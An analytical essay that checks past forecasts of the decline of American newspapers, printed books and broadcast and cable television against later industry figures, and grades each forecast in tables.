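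A better explanation is that publishers had more choices than Cole considered. They could raise prices, and revenue from readers did rise slightly while advertising revenue collapsed. They could also deliver on fewer days, which cuts delivery costs without giving up print. *The State of Local News 2025*, the annual survey from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, found that more than 80% of American dailies now print fewer than seven days a week, and about a quarter print on fewer than four (Metzger, 2025). Several papers share presses in other states. The Minnesota Star Tribune, for example, is printed in Iowa.

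### What newspapers have lost

The damage varies a good deal with the measure. The figures below come from Medill, except for advertising, which is Pew's.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 8,891 (2005) | About 5,400 (2026) | −39% |
| Dailies among them | 1,566 (2005) | Nearly 900 (2026) | −43% |
| Print circulation, dailies and weeklies | About 120 million (2005) | 38 million (2025) | −68% |
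| Advertising revenue | $49 billion (2005) | $9.6 billion (2020) | −80% |
| All newspaper jobs | 365,460 (2005) | 91,550 (2024) | −75% |
| Newsroom jobs | 75,000 (2005) | About 30,000 (2024) | −60% |

Most newspapers still exist, but they sell a third as many copies and employ a quarter as many people. Forecasts of their extinction look badly wrong if judged by the number of titles, but nearly right if judged by advertising revenue. Fortune (2025) undercounts titles at 4,490 because it leaves out the dailies. It also reports that the dailies' circulation has fallen from between 50 and 60 million at the start of the century to just over 15 million.

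Medill counts any paper that prints at least three times a week as a daily, so its count of dailies overstates the industry's health. Fewer than a fifth of these dailies, or fewer than 190 papers, still print every day. In 1982 the country had 768 Sunday papers, so at most about that many dailies can have printed seven days a week. The newspaper "as we know it", in Turner's phrase, is closer to extinction than newspapers in general.

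Employment at American newspapers began to fall well before 2005. They had 455,000 workers in January 1990, and reportearth's *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* puts the loss since then at 82%. Newsrooms have lost a smaller share of their jobs than the rest of the business, which has cut almost four-fifths of its jobs since 2005, including those of printers, drivers and advertising staff. The share of American journalists working for newspapers fell from 71% in 2005 to 29% in 2024.

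Cole said in 2002 that a newspaper reader who dies is not replaced by a new one. That was true, but deaths alone would have produced a much slower decline. Weekday circulation fell by about 5% a year between 2004 and 2022, so many living readers must have stopped taking a printed paper too.

### Forecasts that newspapers would stay healthy

Two years after Turner's speech, the newspaper publishers were cheerful when they met in New York. *Optimism returns to U.S. newspaper industry*, an April 1983 report by the news agency NZPA, quotes the president of their association, William Marcil, as saying of the recent closures that "the industry was strong then and it is stronger now." Circulation rose by a million copies a day in 1982, and shares in the 13 listed companies had gained 75% since August, compared with 43% for the New York Stock Exchange. Industry leaders told The New York Times that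 the most immediate electronic threats had receded and that newspapers were ready to win back ground from television.

For the rest of Turner's ten years, the publishers' forecasts were more accurate than his. But weekday circulation peaked at 63.3 million in 1984, then declined slowly while the population grew. The same report showed that the number of evening papers had fallen from 1,431 to 1,277 in nine years, a warning the publishers evidently did not heed.

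In the mid-1990s, the media critic Jon Katz wrote that new media could make newspapers "more vital, necessary, and useful than ever", in a passage that Elon University has preserved. His forecast can't be scored because he said only that this could happen, but it did not happen by any of the measures in the table.

Miller's 2014 column was a fair but limited reply to Turner, because Miller's paper still existed 33 years later. He added that local newspapers "remain viable because they stay connected to the community" and that the papers in trouble were mostly in big cities. He was right that cities had lost more papers in total. But dailies and non-dailies have declined by almost the same proportion since 2005, 40% and 39%, and most recent closures have been small papers. Of the 360 newspapers that shut between the end of 2019 and May 2022, all but 24 were weeklies serving small communities,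 according to an Associated Press report in Business Standard. In June 2026 one company closed more than a dozen papers in Illinois, and that year's closures left a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois with almost no local journalism.

Cole's mistake was the most surprising of these, because he made it while admitting that he had been too gloomy before. "Everything about the future of newspapers is bright", he wrote in 2018, except for holding the paper in one's hands. The New York Times already had more than 2.5 million digital-only subscribers, and he seems to have expected other papers to follow, but few have. Monthly page views at the websites of 100 of the largest papers fell by more than 40% in the four years to 2025, which Metzger links partly to search engines that answer questions with AI-written summaries. Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026)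 puts the drop in traffic to local newspapers' sites at 50%. Digital publishers cut more than 1,800 journalists' jobs between 2023 and 2024, more than newspapers did.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Slip | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 1981: newspapers gone | 1991 | About 5,400 remain in 2026 | 35 years overdue | Wrong extent |
| Turner, 1981: "very reduced role", read as half of 1981 circulation | 1991 | 2018 or somewhat earlier | Up to 27 years | Right direction but late |
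| US publishers, 1983: ground regained from television | No date | Weekday circulation peaked in 1984 | Not scored | Wrong direction |
| Meyer, 2008: collapse long before 2043 | Before 2043 | Readership falling faster than his line | None | Not yet due |
| Dawson, 2010: US print under 2.5% of advertising | 2017 | Probably the early 2020s | About 4 or 5 years | Right direction but late |
| Cole, 2012: almost all US printed papers gone | 2017 or 2018 | About 5,400 remain in 2026 | 8 or 9 years overdue | Wrong extent |
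| Cole, 2012: national papers print for more than five years | 2017 or 2018 | They did | None | Met by its date |
| Cole, 2018: bright future apart from print | No date | Web traffic and digital journalism jobs fell | Not scored | Wrong direction |

### Looking only a few years ahead

The pace of closures has been much easier to predict than the end of print. The 360 closures up to May 2022 average about 150 a year, and anyone who had carried that rate forward would have predicted later closures well. NPR Illinois (2024) reports 127 closures in the year to September 2024. Medill counted 148 in the following year, including mergers, and 170 between July 2025 and August 2026, or roughly 146 a year. The annual rate hardly changed, although Medill's 2026 article describes this last period as the moment when a stream of closures became "a raging river".

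Projecting the number of surviving papers in the same way would have been less accurate. The projection starts from 6,377 papers in May 2022 and gives about 5,900 for 2025, but the actual count was about 5,400. Part of the gap may come from the definition of a newspaper, because Medill checks each year that the papers on its list still publish original local news.

Medill now makes its own forecasts, which are unusually easy to check. In 2025 it listed 249 counties that had only one local news source and, by its statistical model, a better than 40% chance of losing it within ten years. If the model is right, at least 100 of them should have none by 2035. In the first year, the number of American counties without a local news source rose by 26, to 238, though some of the 26 may not have been on the list.

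Dick Tofel, a co-founder of the investigative news organisation ProPublica, told Medill in 2026 that a recession would bring "an enormous number of failures very soon thereafter", and that without one the "slow bleed" would continue. He also thinks the big-city papers owned by financial firms are going out of business, but he did not say when.

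## Printed books, from the phonograph to the e-reader

Print has held up far better in books than in newspapers. In 2025, printed copies brought in 76.3% of American publishers' revenue from trade books (those sold to general readers), while e-books and downloaded audiobooks together brought in 21.5%, according to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report*. People have forecast the end of the printed book since at least 1894, and from 2000 the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) put figures and dates on its decline. PwC made several such forecasts over the years, which show how its errors changed as the evidence came in.

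### Talking books and classroom films

In August 1894 Scribner's Magazine published "The End of Books", a story by the French book collector Octave Uzanne. The Public Domain Review's *Octave Uzanne’s “The End of Books” (1894)* describes the opening, in which friends walk home from a physicist's lecture on when the world will end. One of them forecasts that over the next hundred years printing will "fall into desuetude" because people will listen to phonograph recordings instead.

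Murphy's *Books Are Dead, Long Live Books* (2003) quotes details from the story. On walks, people would carry recordings on cylinders that were as light as penholders and held five or six hundred words each. Authors would record their own books, and admirers would praise a writer's voice instead of his style. The story is fiction and partly satire, so it shouldn't be scored as a forecast. But the historian Matthew Rubery, cited in *Book Business*, found that several writers of the late 1800s seriously argued that the recorded book was what books had always been meant to be.

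Arthur Train made a similar forecast in Harper's in 1938, with microfilm in place of the phonograph. He wrote that the "man of 1988" would own few books and read at home from tiny reels of film projected onto a screen. Libraries adopted microfilm, but households never did.

Thomas Edison, the inventor of the phonograph, expected film to replace schoolbooks. According to Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025), the most quoted version of this prediction dates from 1922, but he had already set a deadline in the New York Dramatic Mirror of 9 July 1913. A newspaper version of that interview, *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*, has almost the same words. "Books will soon be obsolete in the public schools," Edison said, and "Our school system will be completely changed inside of ten years." He gave the ten-year deadline for the school system and said only "soon" for the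 books, but he was plainly describing a single change.

Edison also had a commercial interest in replacing books with film. In 1911 he planned to rent films to schools for $8 a week, and the next year he said he meant "to try to do away with schoolbooks". By 1925 he admitted that film had so far succeeded as entertainment but not in schools, and he blamed educators for failing to respond. He then predicted that textbooks would remain the main medium of teaching for only another ten years. His most accurate statement came in July 1911, when he said that film would "largely supplement the art of printing".

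### PwC's forecasts, 2000 to 2014

PwC made its first forecast before most people had seen an e-book. Milliot (2000), in *Two Studies See Healthy Book Market Ahead*, reported that the firm expected "electronic books" to make up 26% of all unit sales by 2004. The category included any downloaded material and print-on-demand titles, which are paper books. For trade books alone, PwC expected consumer spending on these products to rise from $53 million in 2000 to $2.7 billion in 2004.

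E-books made up only 0.5% of trade publishers' revenue in 2006, two years after PwC's forecast period ended, according to publishers' association figures reported in *Ebook Sales Made Up 22.5% of U.S. Trade Publisher Revenues in 2012* (Price, 2013). Trade e-book sales then rose from $64 million in 2008 to $3.04 billion in 2012, a 48-fold increase, according to Publishers Weekly. PwC had forecast a 51-fold increase over four years from nearly the same starting point, so it predicted the boom's growth almost exactly but eight years too early. One of its partners had said that the growth depended on more people owning reading devices, and sales did take off once Amazon's Kindle and then Barnes & Noble's Nook were on sale.

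The investment bank Veronis Suhler made a more accurate forecast in a rival study in 2000. It expected little growth in consumer e-books by 2004 and thought the internet would matter mainly as a place to buy printed books.

PwC made its later forecasts during and just after the boom. In 2012 it expected e-books to account for half of American consumer book spending by 2016, in a market worth $21 billion, according to paidContent's *What will the global e-book market look like by 2016?*. A year later, paidContent's *the U.S. consumer ebook market will be bigger than the print book* (2013) reported that PwC forecast $8.2 billion of e-book sales in 2017, slightly more than print. In 2014 PwC executive Chris Lederer told Publishers Weekly that consumer books would reach a "tipping point" in 2018. The firm also expected British e-book sales to rise from £380 million to £1 billion by 2018, while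 print fell to £912 million, according to The Independent's *E-books to overtake printed books by 2018, report says*.

The American forecasts made in 2012, 2013 and 2014 therefore each put the change four years away. By 2018 PwC had dropped the idea. *Gutenberg's Revenge* (2018), in PwC's magazine strategy+business, reported a new forecast that worldwide sales of physical books would grow by about 1% a year until 2022.

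| PwC forecast | Outcome | Size of miss | Slip | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000: electronic formats 26% of US unit sales by 2004 | E-books 0.5% of trade revenue in 2006 | About 50 times too high, comparing units with revenue | 22 years overdue | Wrong extent |
| 2000: $2.7 billion of US trade spending by 2004 | $64 million in 2008, $3.04 billion in 2012 | More than 40 times too high | About 8 years | Right direction but late |
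| 2012: half of US consumer book spending by 2016 | 14% of trade revenue | 3.5 times too high | 10 years overdue | Wrong direction |
| 2013: $8.2 billion in the US by 2017, ahead of print | About $2.0 billion, or 12.8% of trade revenue | 4 times too high | 9 years overdue | Wrong direction |
| 2014: US "tipping point" in 2018 | E-books about 10% of trade revenue in 2025 | Not a numerical forecast | 8 years overdue | Wrong direction |
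| 2014: £1 billion in Britain by 2018, ahead of print | £251 million | 4 times too high | 8 years overdue | Wrong direction |

The first row is graded "wrong extent" because the category was so broad that nobody can show it ever reached 26%. The last four are graded "wrong direction" because PwC expected publishers' e-book sales to grow as a share of the market, but they shrank. Publishers Weekly (2018) reports that these sales fell from 21.4% of American trade revenue in 2013 to 12.8% in 2017.

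PwC forecast the size of the whole market much more accurately. In 2013 it predicted that Americans would spend $16.1 billion on trade books in 2017, print and digital combined. Publishers' trade revenue that year was $15.95 billion. Almost all of PwC's error was in how it divided the total between print and digital.

### What publishers' figures leave out

These outcomes are based on publishers' revenue, while PwC was forecasting consumer spending, including on self-published books. The association counts self-published books only if they have an ISBN, the standard book number, and many e-books on Amazon do not. Ingram (2015), in *No, e-book sales are not falling, despite what publishers say*, objected on these grounds when newspapers reported that year that e-book sales were falling. Amazon publishes no figures that would settle the matter, but it told Publishers Weekly that its Kindle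 book sales grew in 2017.

The largest estimate of the gap comes from Author Earnings, a website that inferred sales from Amazon's bestseller rankings. It estimated that publishers' figures for 2017 left out two-thirds of American e-book purchases and nearly half the money spent on them, GeekWire reported. The analyst Michael Cader thought publishers still received about 80% of e-book money because their prices were higher, according to the publishing journalist Jane Friedman.

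PwC's forecasts were too high even by the larger estimate. Doubling publishers' e-book revenue for 2017 gives about $4.1 billion, which is half of the $8.2 billion PwC forecast and 23% of the enlarged market. The same adjustment for 2016 gives e-books a 25% share, half of what PwC expected. In Britain, the publishers' association began including an estimate for self-published and digital-only books in its 2018 figures. The Bookseller reports that this added £65 million, which is already included in the £251 million in the table.

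The difference between consumers' spending and publishers' revenue is fairly small for the 2013 forecast. PwC put American e-book sales in 2012 at $3.35 billion, about a tenth more than the publishers' own figure. PwC's 2012 forecast used a wider measure, with a market of $19.5 billion in 2011, so percentages are a safer comparison than dollars for that forecast.

### How forecasters extended the boom

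Anyone forecasting in 2012 had just watched e-book sales grow at extraordinary rates:

| Year | US trade e-book sales, $ million | Growth | Added in the year, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 64 | | |
| 2009 | 291 | 354% | 227 |
| 2010 | 869 | 198% | 578 |
| 2011 | 2,109 | 142% | 1,240 |
| 2012 | 3,042 | 44% | 933 |

Len Vlahos, a former head of the Book Industry Study Group, a research body, recalled that nearly everyone he talked to expected books to go "the way of digital music". FIPP's *The plot twist*, which quotes him, says analysts had expected e-books to overtake print by 2015.

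PwC's forecasts extended e-books' growth in dollars rather than their percentage growth. To get from $3.35 billion in 2012 to $8.2 billion in 2017, e-book sales had to grow by $970 million a year, almost the same as the $933 million they had added in 2012. At 2011's percentage growth rate, they would have reached about $175 billion by 2016, more than six times the revenue of the entire American book industry. PwC's approach still assumed that as many new purchases would move to screens in the fifth year as in the first, although it looked cautious because the percentage growth fell every year.

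There was already reason to doubt the forecast, because e-book revenue had grown by fewer dollars in 2012 than in 2011. Publishers Weekly concluded from the trend that print and digital books could coexist. A reader commenting on paidContent's 2012 article called PwC's forecast "a little over-optimistic" and wrote that the steady growth in its charts would be hard to sustain as the market approached saturation. Publishers' e-book revenue peaked at $3.24 billion in 2013 and had fallen to $2.26 billion by 2016, according to the Association of American Publishers' *Book Publishing Annual StatShot Survey Reveals Religious Crossover and Inspirational Books* (2017).

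Forecasters also assumed that all readers would behave like those who had switched first, who mostly read novels. Lederer acknowledged in 2014 that romance and science fiction were ahead, but he expected nonfiction, children's books and books with colour photographs to "start to catch up". E-books' share of the children's market instead fell from 8.6% in 2012 to 3.3% in 2016, when they still had 33% of adult fiction. An S-shaped substitution curve would have allowed for the slowdown, but a forecaster would still have had to guess where it would flatten, which was at very different levels for romances and picture books.

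### Why readers stopped switching

Publishers and analysts blamed e-book prices more than anything else. Under new contracts in 2015, large publishers set their own e-book prices, and the average price of a trade e-book rose to about $9. Jonathan Stolper of the research firm Nielsen called price "the most important and most influential barrier" for e-book buyers, and Jane Friedman thought this left "no room for argument". Author Earnings estimated that Amazon's total e-book sales, including cheap self-published titles, grew by 4% in 2016 while those of traditional publishers fell by 16%, which supports this explanation.

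Higher e-book prices in 2015 may well have caused the steep fall in sales in 2015 and 2016, but sales had already stopped growing by 2014. Publishers Weekly (2017) gives e-book sales at the publishers that report to the research firm NPD as 215 million copies in 2012, 243 million in 2013, 238 million in 2014, 210 million in 2015 and 179 million in 2016.

Readers' tastes probably explain some of the rest. David Walter of NPD pointed to people giving up dedicated e-readers for phones, and Jim Milliot of Publishers Weekly thought people who looked at screens all day at work did not want another in the evening. PwC's magazine compared e-books with music, where a streaming subscription gave people far more songs for far less money. No e-book service offered such a bargain, partly because the five biggest publishers kept their books out of the main subscriptions. In 2018 Amazon charged $14.99 for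 the e-book of a bestselling thriller and $12.38 for the paperback.

### Negroponte's five years

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a more drastic forecast than PwC. At a technology conference in August 2010, he said that printed books would be "dead" within five years, according to Stabroek News' *The evolution of books* (2010). He repeated the forecast on CNN in October, saying of the end of the physical book, "It will be in five years" (Combs (2010), in *Will physical books be gone in five years?*).

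By "dead" he probably meant that e-books would replace print as the dominant form, not that nobody would print another book after 2015. Even on that reading he was wrong, since e-books had about 17% of the American trade market in 2015. In a survey that year, 63% of American adults said they had read a printed book in the past twelve months, and 27% said they had read an e-book.

His evidence was weak. He cited Amazon's announcement that it was selling more e-books than hardcovers, but Amazon was only one online shop, and it also sold the leading e-reader. Across the publishers in NPD's figures, hardcovers outsold e-books by 180 million to 69 million in 2010, and all the main printed formats together outsold e-books almost ten to one.

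His other argument came from One Laptop per Child, which he had founded to supply computers to children in poor countries. Half a million people in Africa might want books, he said, and "you can't send the physical thing", whereas a hundred laptops with a hundred books each would give a village 10,000. In *Five years?*, a post on a literary agency's blog, John (2010) granted that people with no books would choose the laptop. But this is weak evidence about countries where shops and libraries already had plenty of printed books.

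Negroponte had made much the same forecast fifteen years earlier. In early 1995 he told a conference of American printers that digital information would replace printed material in five years. M. Richard Vinocur described the speech in the trade magazine American Printer, and the Elon/Pew Predictions Database preserves his account. Negroponte reasoned that online services were growing by 10% a month and that half the population would be online by the end of the century. Growth of 10% a month compounds to about 300-fold in five years, so he was assuming that a boom would continue, even more boldly than PwC later did. And many people could go online without giving up paper, as office workers did when they printed their email.

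Vinocur noted that Negroponte was promoting a printed book at the time. Vinocur hoped to last until 2000 so that he could tell Negroponte "I've heard that song before" when Negroponte again said print would be dead in five years.

### Forecasts that print would hold

Deloitte, another large accounting and consulting firm, took the opposite view from PwC. Its *Print is alive and well* (2015) predicted that print would bring in more than 80% of the world's book revenue that year and about 75% in Britain. Deloitte argued that young people still liked printed books, though they had largely given up CDs and printed newspapers. In one British study, 62% of people aged 16 to 24 preferred buying printed books to buying e-books, and the first novel by the video blogger Zoella, whose fans were mostly teenagers, had sold 20 printed copies for every electronic one.

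Deloitte's forecast held. According to *Publishers Say E-Book Sales Fell in the U.K. Last Year* (Meyer, 2016), British publishers sold £2,760 million of physical books and £554 million of e-books in 2015, so print had 83% of the total. Deloitte was too cautious by eight percentage points, although counting self-published e-books would narrow the gap. Its task was also much easier than PwC's, because it was forecasting only one year ahead and publishers' e-book sales in the United States had already peaked.

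Tim Waterstone, founder of the British bookshop chain Waterstones, disputed PwC's forecast in 2014. He said that the e-book's share was already falling in America and would fall in Britain too. He had a bookseller's bias towards print, but he was right on both points. British publishers' revenue from consumer e-books fell by a fifth between 2014 and 2018, a much smaller drop than the crash The Independent reported him as expecting.

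A few people went further and doubted that e-books would catch on at all. In February 2009 a writer for Harvard's Nieman Foundation had a hunch that "The Kindle is going to fail" and that it would never be "the iPod of books" (Nieman Lab's *Why the Kindle will fail* (2009)). American e-book sales then rose tenfold in three years, so the first prediction was clearly too pessimistic. The second has proved more accurate, since e-readers never displaced printed books the way digital music displaced CDs.

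| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Slip | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison, 1913: books obsolete in public schools | 1923 | Edison conceded in 1925 that schools had not taken up film | 103 years overdue | Wrong extent |
| Edison, 1925: textbooks no longer the main medium of teaching | 1935 | Film did not replace them | 91 years overdue | Wrong extent |
| Train, 1938: few books at home, read from film | 1988 | Households never adopted microfilm | 38 years overdue | Wrong extent |
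| Negroponte, 1995: digital information replaces print | 2000 | Print survived | 26 years overdue | Wrong extent |
| Veronis Suhler, 2000: little growth in consumer e-books | 2004 | E-books 0.5% of trade revenue in 2006 | None | Met by its date |
| Nieman Lab, 2009: the Kindle will fail | No date | E-book sales rose tenfold by 2012 | Not scored | Wrong direction |
| Negroponte, 2010: print "dead", read as no longer dominant | 2015 | E-books had about 17% of the US trade market | 11 years overdue | Wrong extent |
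| Waterstone, 2014: e-book share to fall in Britain | No date | E-book revenue fell by a fifth by 2018 | Not scored | Right direction |
| Deloitte, 2015: print about 75% of British sales | 2015 | 83% | None | Met by its date |

### Readers and sales in 2025

Many more people read e-books than one would expect from their share of revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Americans still opt for print books over digital or audio versions*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,046 American adults from October 2025. In the previous twelve months, 64% had read a printed book, 31% had read an e-book and 26% had listened to an audiobook. In 2011 the figures were 72%, 17% and 11%, although Pew has since changed from telephone interviews to a mixture of web and telephone. Many people who read e-books also read printed books, and anyone who read even one e-book in the year is counted in the e-book figure.

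Deloitte was also right about young readers. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 had read a printed book, about the same as the 65% of those over 64. The younger group was much more likely to read e-books (41% to 23%), but read them in addition to print. Young adults have not taken up printed newspapers in the same way.

Publishers Weekly (2026) reports that Americans bought 163.5 million printed books in the first quarter of 2026, 3.1% fewer than a year before. This decline covers only one quarter and is far smaller than the collapse that PwC forecast. Publishers' e-book revenue was $2.2 billion in 2025, still about a third below its 2013 peak.

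### The paperback that disappeared and the audiobook that grew

Sales did collapse for one kind of printed book, the mass-market paperback, a small, cheap edition that Americans used to buy at newsstands, supermarkets and petrol stations. In 1979 publishers sold 387 million of them, compared with 82 million hardcovers and about 59 million of the larger trade paperbacks. Sales had fallen to 131 million by 2004, then fell another 84% to 21 million by 2024, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). In 2024 they made up about 1% of trade revenue. Readerlink, the distributor whose customers made 60% to 70% of mass-market sales, then decided to stop handling these paperbacks at the end of 2025.

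E-books probably caused much of the drop in mass-market paperback sales around 2011. Mass-market sales fell from 110 million copies in 2010 to 66 million in 2012, while e-book sales at the publishers reporting to NPD tripled. Both were cheap ways to read popular fiction, so it makes sense that one replaced the other. But the decline had begun by 1996, when the independent wholesalers who stocked newsstands were already disappearing. Some readers also moved to more expensive print. The Week's *The end of mass-market paperbacks* describes romance readers paying three or four times as much for hardcovers with decorated edges. None of the forecasts above singled out the mass-market paperback. PwC expected printed books as a whole to give way, but the loss fell mainly on mass-market paperbacks, which had the least to offer beyond a low price.

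PwC also failed to foresee the growth of audiobooks. Its 2014 forecast counted audio together with printed books and expected their combined American consumer sales to shrink by 6% a year. In 2018 its magazine still called audio "a small niche". Publishers' revenue from downloaded audiobooks rose from $299 million in 2012 to $2.36 billion in 2024 and $2.5 billion in 2025. Sales and growth rates in Publishers Weekly suggest that it passed e-book revenue for the first time in 2024. Uzanne's friends had come closer than PwC in 1894. They imagined people walking about with recorded books in their pockets, and were wrong mainly in supposing that the same people would stop reading.

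## Broadcast and cable television against streaming

The dates set by almost all the forecasts about printed books have passed, but the main forecasts about linear television run into the 2030s. Linear television is what people watch on a channel at its scheduled time, by broadcast, cable or satellite. The writer George Gilder predicted that it would last only until the end of the twentieth century. Reed Hastings, co-founder of the streaming company Netflix, has given several different timetables since 2013. Americans began to spend more time on streaming than on broadcast and cable combined in May 2025, or perhaps only in August 2026, depending on how one estimates the audience.

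### Gilder's telecomputer

In *Life After Television* (1990), Gilder predicted that the "telecomputer", a personal computer adapted for video and linked to others by optical fibre, would make television irrelevant. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, people would call up any station or newspaper, choose from endless specialised programmes and send out their own video.

In the expanded 1994 edition of *Life After Television*, excerpted by Elon University, Gilder wrote that telephone and television revenues were at an all-time peak, but that the industries built around the two machines "will not survive the century". He added that television's overthrow was "at hand". A 1995 magazine summary of the original 1990 book reports his view that television and telephones were "dying", but gives no date.

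The century ended in 2000, so Gilder's forecast is 26 years overdue and gets the grade "wrong extent". He described the replacement much more accurately. YouTube, where anyone can post a video, is now the most-watched streaming service on American televisions, and a television set that runs apps is close to a telecomputer.

### Hastings's changing dates

Netflix published Hastings's first forecast on 25 April 2013, in an 11-page document, "Netflix Long Term View". Its shares had risen about 25% in three days, according to Gruenwedel's *Reed Hastings Manifesto* (2013). Hastings wrote that internet television would replace linear television "over the coming decades and across the world". TV Technology's *Netflix unveils plan to replace broadcast television* quotes two more forecasts, that apps would replace channels and that remote controls would disappear.

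A year later he rewrote the document, and Quartz's *The track-changes version of Netflix's vision for the future of TV* shows the edits. He changed "will replace" to "is replacing" and now described remote controls as "disappearing". By July 2021 Netflix had dropped the forecast about remote controls, though it still complained that they were complicated.

Hastings first gave a firm date in 2014, when he said the age of broadcast television "will probably last until 2030" and compared it to the horse, which was good until people had cars. The headline of Business Insider's *Netflix CEO* made the claim stronger, with "Broadcast TV Will Die Within 16 Years". In May 2015 he told a conference in Berlin that linear television would decline, and internet television rise, "every year for the next 20 years". Ingram (2015), in *Reed Hastings on the future of non-linear television*, thought this might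 be too conservative.

The 2021 version of the Netflix document made a milder forecast, that "in a few decades" linear television would be like the fixed-line telephone, "no longer mainstream". But in July 2022 Hastings told stock analysts, "It's definitely the end of linear TV over the next five to 10 years."

These forecasts differ widely in how much decline they require. The 2015 forecast would be correct even if linear television lost just 1% of its audience each year, which would leave it with more than four-fifths of its viewers after 20 years. Linear television could survive under the 2021 forecast, as landlines have, but not under the 2022 forecast. Taken literally, the 2015 and 2022 forecasts can't both come true, because linear television can't end by 2032 and also keep declining until 2035.

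Hastings ran Netflix, which stood to gain if streaming replaced broadcast and cable television. On the day he announced "the end of linear TV", he also had to explain why Netflix had lost 970,000 subscribers in three months, informitv reported. His position gave him good information but also a motive to predict that streaming would win, so his forecasts need checking against figures from outside Netflix.

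### What Nielsen counts

The usual source for viewing shares is the Gauge, a monthly summary that the audience-measurement company Nielsen has published since 2021. It divides the time Americans spend using television sets into streaming, broadcast, cable and "other", which includes video games and discs. It excludes viewing on phones and laptops.

Some television watched over the internet does not count as streaming. According to the method notes on Nielsen's *The Gauge*, a live channel watched through an app such as YouTube TV counts as broadcast or cable, as does a programme recorded and watched within seven days. But traditional networks' programmes count as streaming when people watch them on the networks' own streaming services, even live. During the 2026 football World Cup, the Spanish-language network Telemundo also showed its matches on the streaming service Peacock, which raised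 Peacock's share. The same match could therefore count as broadcast or streaming, depending on how a household watched it.

| Month | Streaming | Broadcast and cable |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | About 26% | About 65% |
| June 2022 | 33.7% | 57.5% |
| June 2024 | 40.3% | 47.7% |
| August 2024 | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| May 2025 | 44.8% | 44.2% |
| August 2025 | 46.4% | 41.6% |
| January 2026 | 47.0% | 42.7% |
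| July 2026 | 49.0% | 38.2% |
| August 2026 | 49.6% | 36.4% |

The 2021 figures are estimates calculated from the growth rates in Front Office Sports' *Streaming Tops Linear for First Time, Sports Still Key to TV's Resilience* (2025). Broadcast and cable together first fell below half of TV viewing in July 2023, according to the same article. Nielsen counted live channels watched in apps as streaming until February 2023, so streaming has probably grown slightly more than the table shows.

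In August 2026, the latest month available, streaming still accounted for just under half of all television time. Its share rose from July even though streaming viewing fell by 3.2%, because total viewing fell by 4.4%, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*. Broadcast viewing fell by 14% after the World Cup ended.

Sport causes much of this movement. Broadcast viewing normally falls by 4% or 5% in July, but Nielsen's *TV Usage Kicks Usual Summer Slowdown, Fueled by World Cup and Streaming* (2026) reports a rise of 1% during the World Cup. In autumn the National Football League (NFL) brings viewers back. On Sundays in October 2025, broadcast television's share rose by an average of 5.3 points, according to Sports Video Group's *Nielsen's The Gauge* (2025). Comparing August with the following January would suggest that linear television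 was recovering, so it is safer to compare the same month in different years.

Hastings was right that streaming would grow, but little of the growth since he forecast the end of Netflix's rivals has gone to Netflix. Its share of television time rose from 7.7% in June 2022 to 8.8% in January 2026, but was back at 7.7% in August 2026. YouTube's share rose from 6.9% to 15.8% between June 2022 and August 2026. The old television companies have also kept more of their audience than the table suggests. In August 2026 the streaming services of Disney, Paramount, Fox, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery together accounted for 12% of television time, almost a quarter of all streaming. These companies are moving into the new medium, as CBS and NBC did when television replaced network radio.

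### When did streaming overtake?

In early 2026 Nielsen changed how it estimated what equipment households had. It had relied on its own volunteer panels, but the industry's self-regulator asked for an independent source, so Nielsen adopted a survey by the Advertising Research Foundation. The new survey showed that Nielsen had been undercounting traditional television viewers (Peterson, 2026, *Future of TV Briefing*).

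The effect was large. Under the new method, streaming had 41.9% of viewing in February 2026 and linear television had 47.4%, according to unreleased figures in Coffee (2026), *Delayed Nielsen Data Will Show Traditional TV Back on Top (for Now)*. Streaming companies objected, and Nielsen put off using the method in the Gauge until the autumn. A trade group representing the television networks called the delays "indefensible manipulations", according to TheWrap's *The Fight Over Nielsen's Gauge Measurement Changes Goes Beyond Frustrated Streamers*. Nielsen replied that the group's members included its own competitors.

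Nielsen then published the February figures using the old method, which put streaming at 48% and linear television at 41.7% (Aune, 2026, *Streaming Takes the Top Spot for Another Month*). Both sets of February figures include the Super Bowl and the Winter Olympics, so the whole difference comes from the method. The new method lowered streaming's share by 6.1 points and raised linear television's by 5.7.

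If the correction were the same in every month, streaming would have overtaken broadcast and cable combined in August 2026, not May 2025. It would have been about one percentage point behind in July 2026 and ahead by about 43.5% to 42.1% in August. This estimate is weak because it relies on one month's correction, and Nielsen may refine the method before using it. Still, the crossover date that most articles give could easily be a year too early.

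Nielsen plans to publish its September and October 2026 figures together, using the new method. The change will probably make linear television's share jump, and anyone comparing the new figures with those from 2025 could wrongly conclude that its decline has stopped.

### Has linear television declined every year?

The 2015 forecast is the easiest to test before its date, because a single year of growth would disprove it. Comparing Junes avoids most of the seasonal swings. Broadcast and cable had a combined share of 57.5% in June 2022 and slightly over 50% in June 2023, since July was the first month below half. *Broadcast TV in no man's land as younger viewers flock to streaming* (Bauder, 2025) reports 47.7% for June 2024 and 41.9% for June 2025. The changes Nielsen reported for July 2026 imply about 39% that June. Linear television has therefore lost share every year since the Gauge began,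 even in the year of the World Cup, and streaming has gained every year.

That covers only five of the 11 years since Hastings spoke. Ingram reported that traditional television companies were losing subscribers every quarter in 2015, but subscribers can leave without total viewing falling. The most likely exception is 2020, when lockdowns kept people at home. Hastings also did not say whether he meant hours watched or share of viewing. In a year when people watched more television overall, linear television could lose share without losing hours.

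### What 2030 and 2032 would have to show

The claim that broadcast television will last until 2030 would fail early if broadcasters shut down in 2028. The claim that linear television will end by 2032 could come true early, but it cannot fail until the last day of the period. While linear channels are still operating before that date, its grade is "not yet due", however well or badly they are doing.

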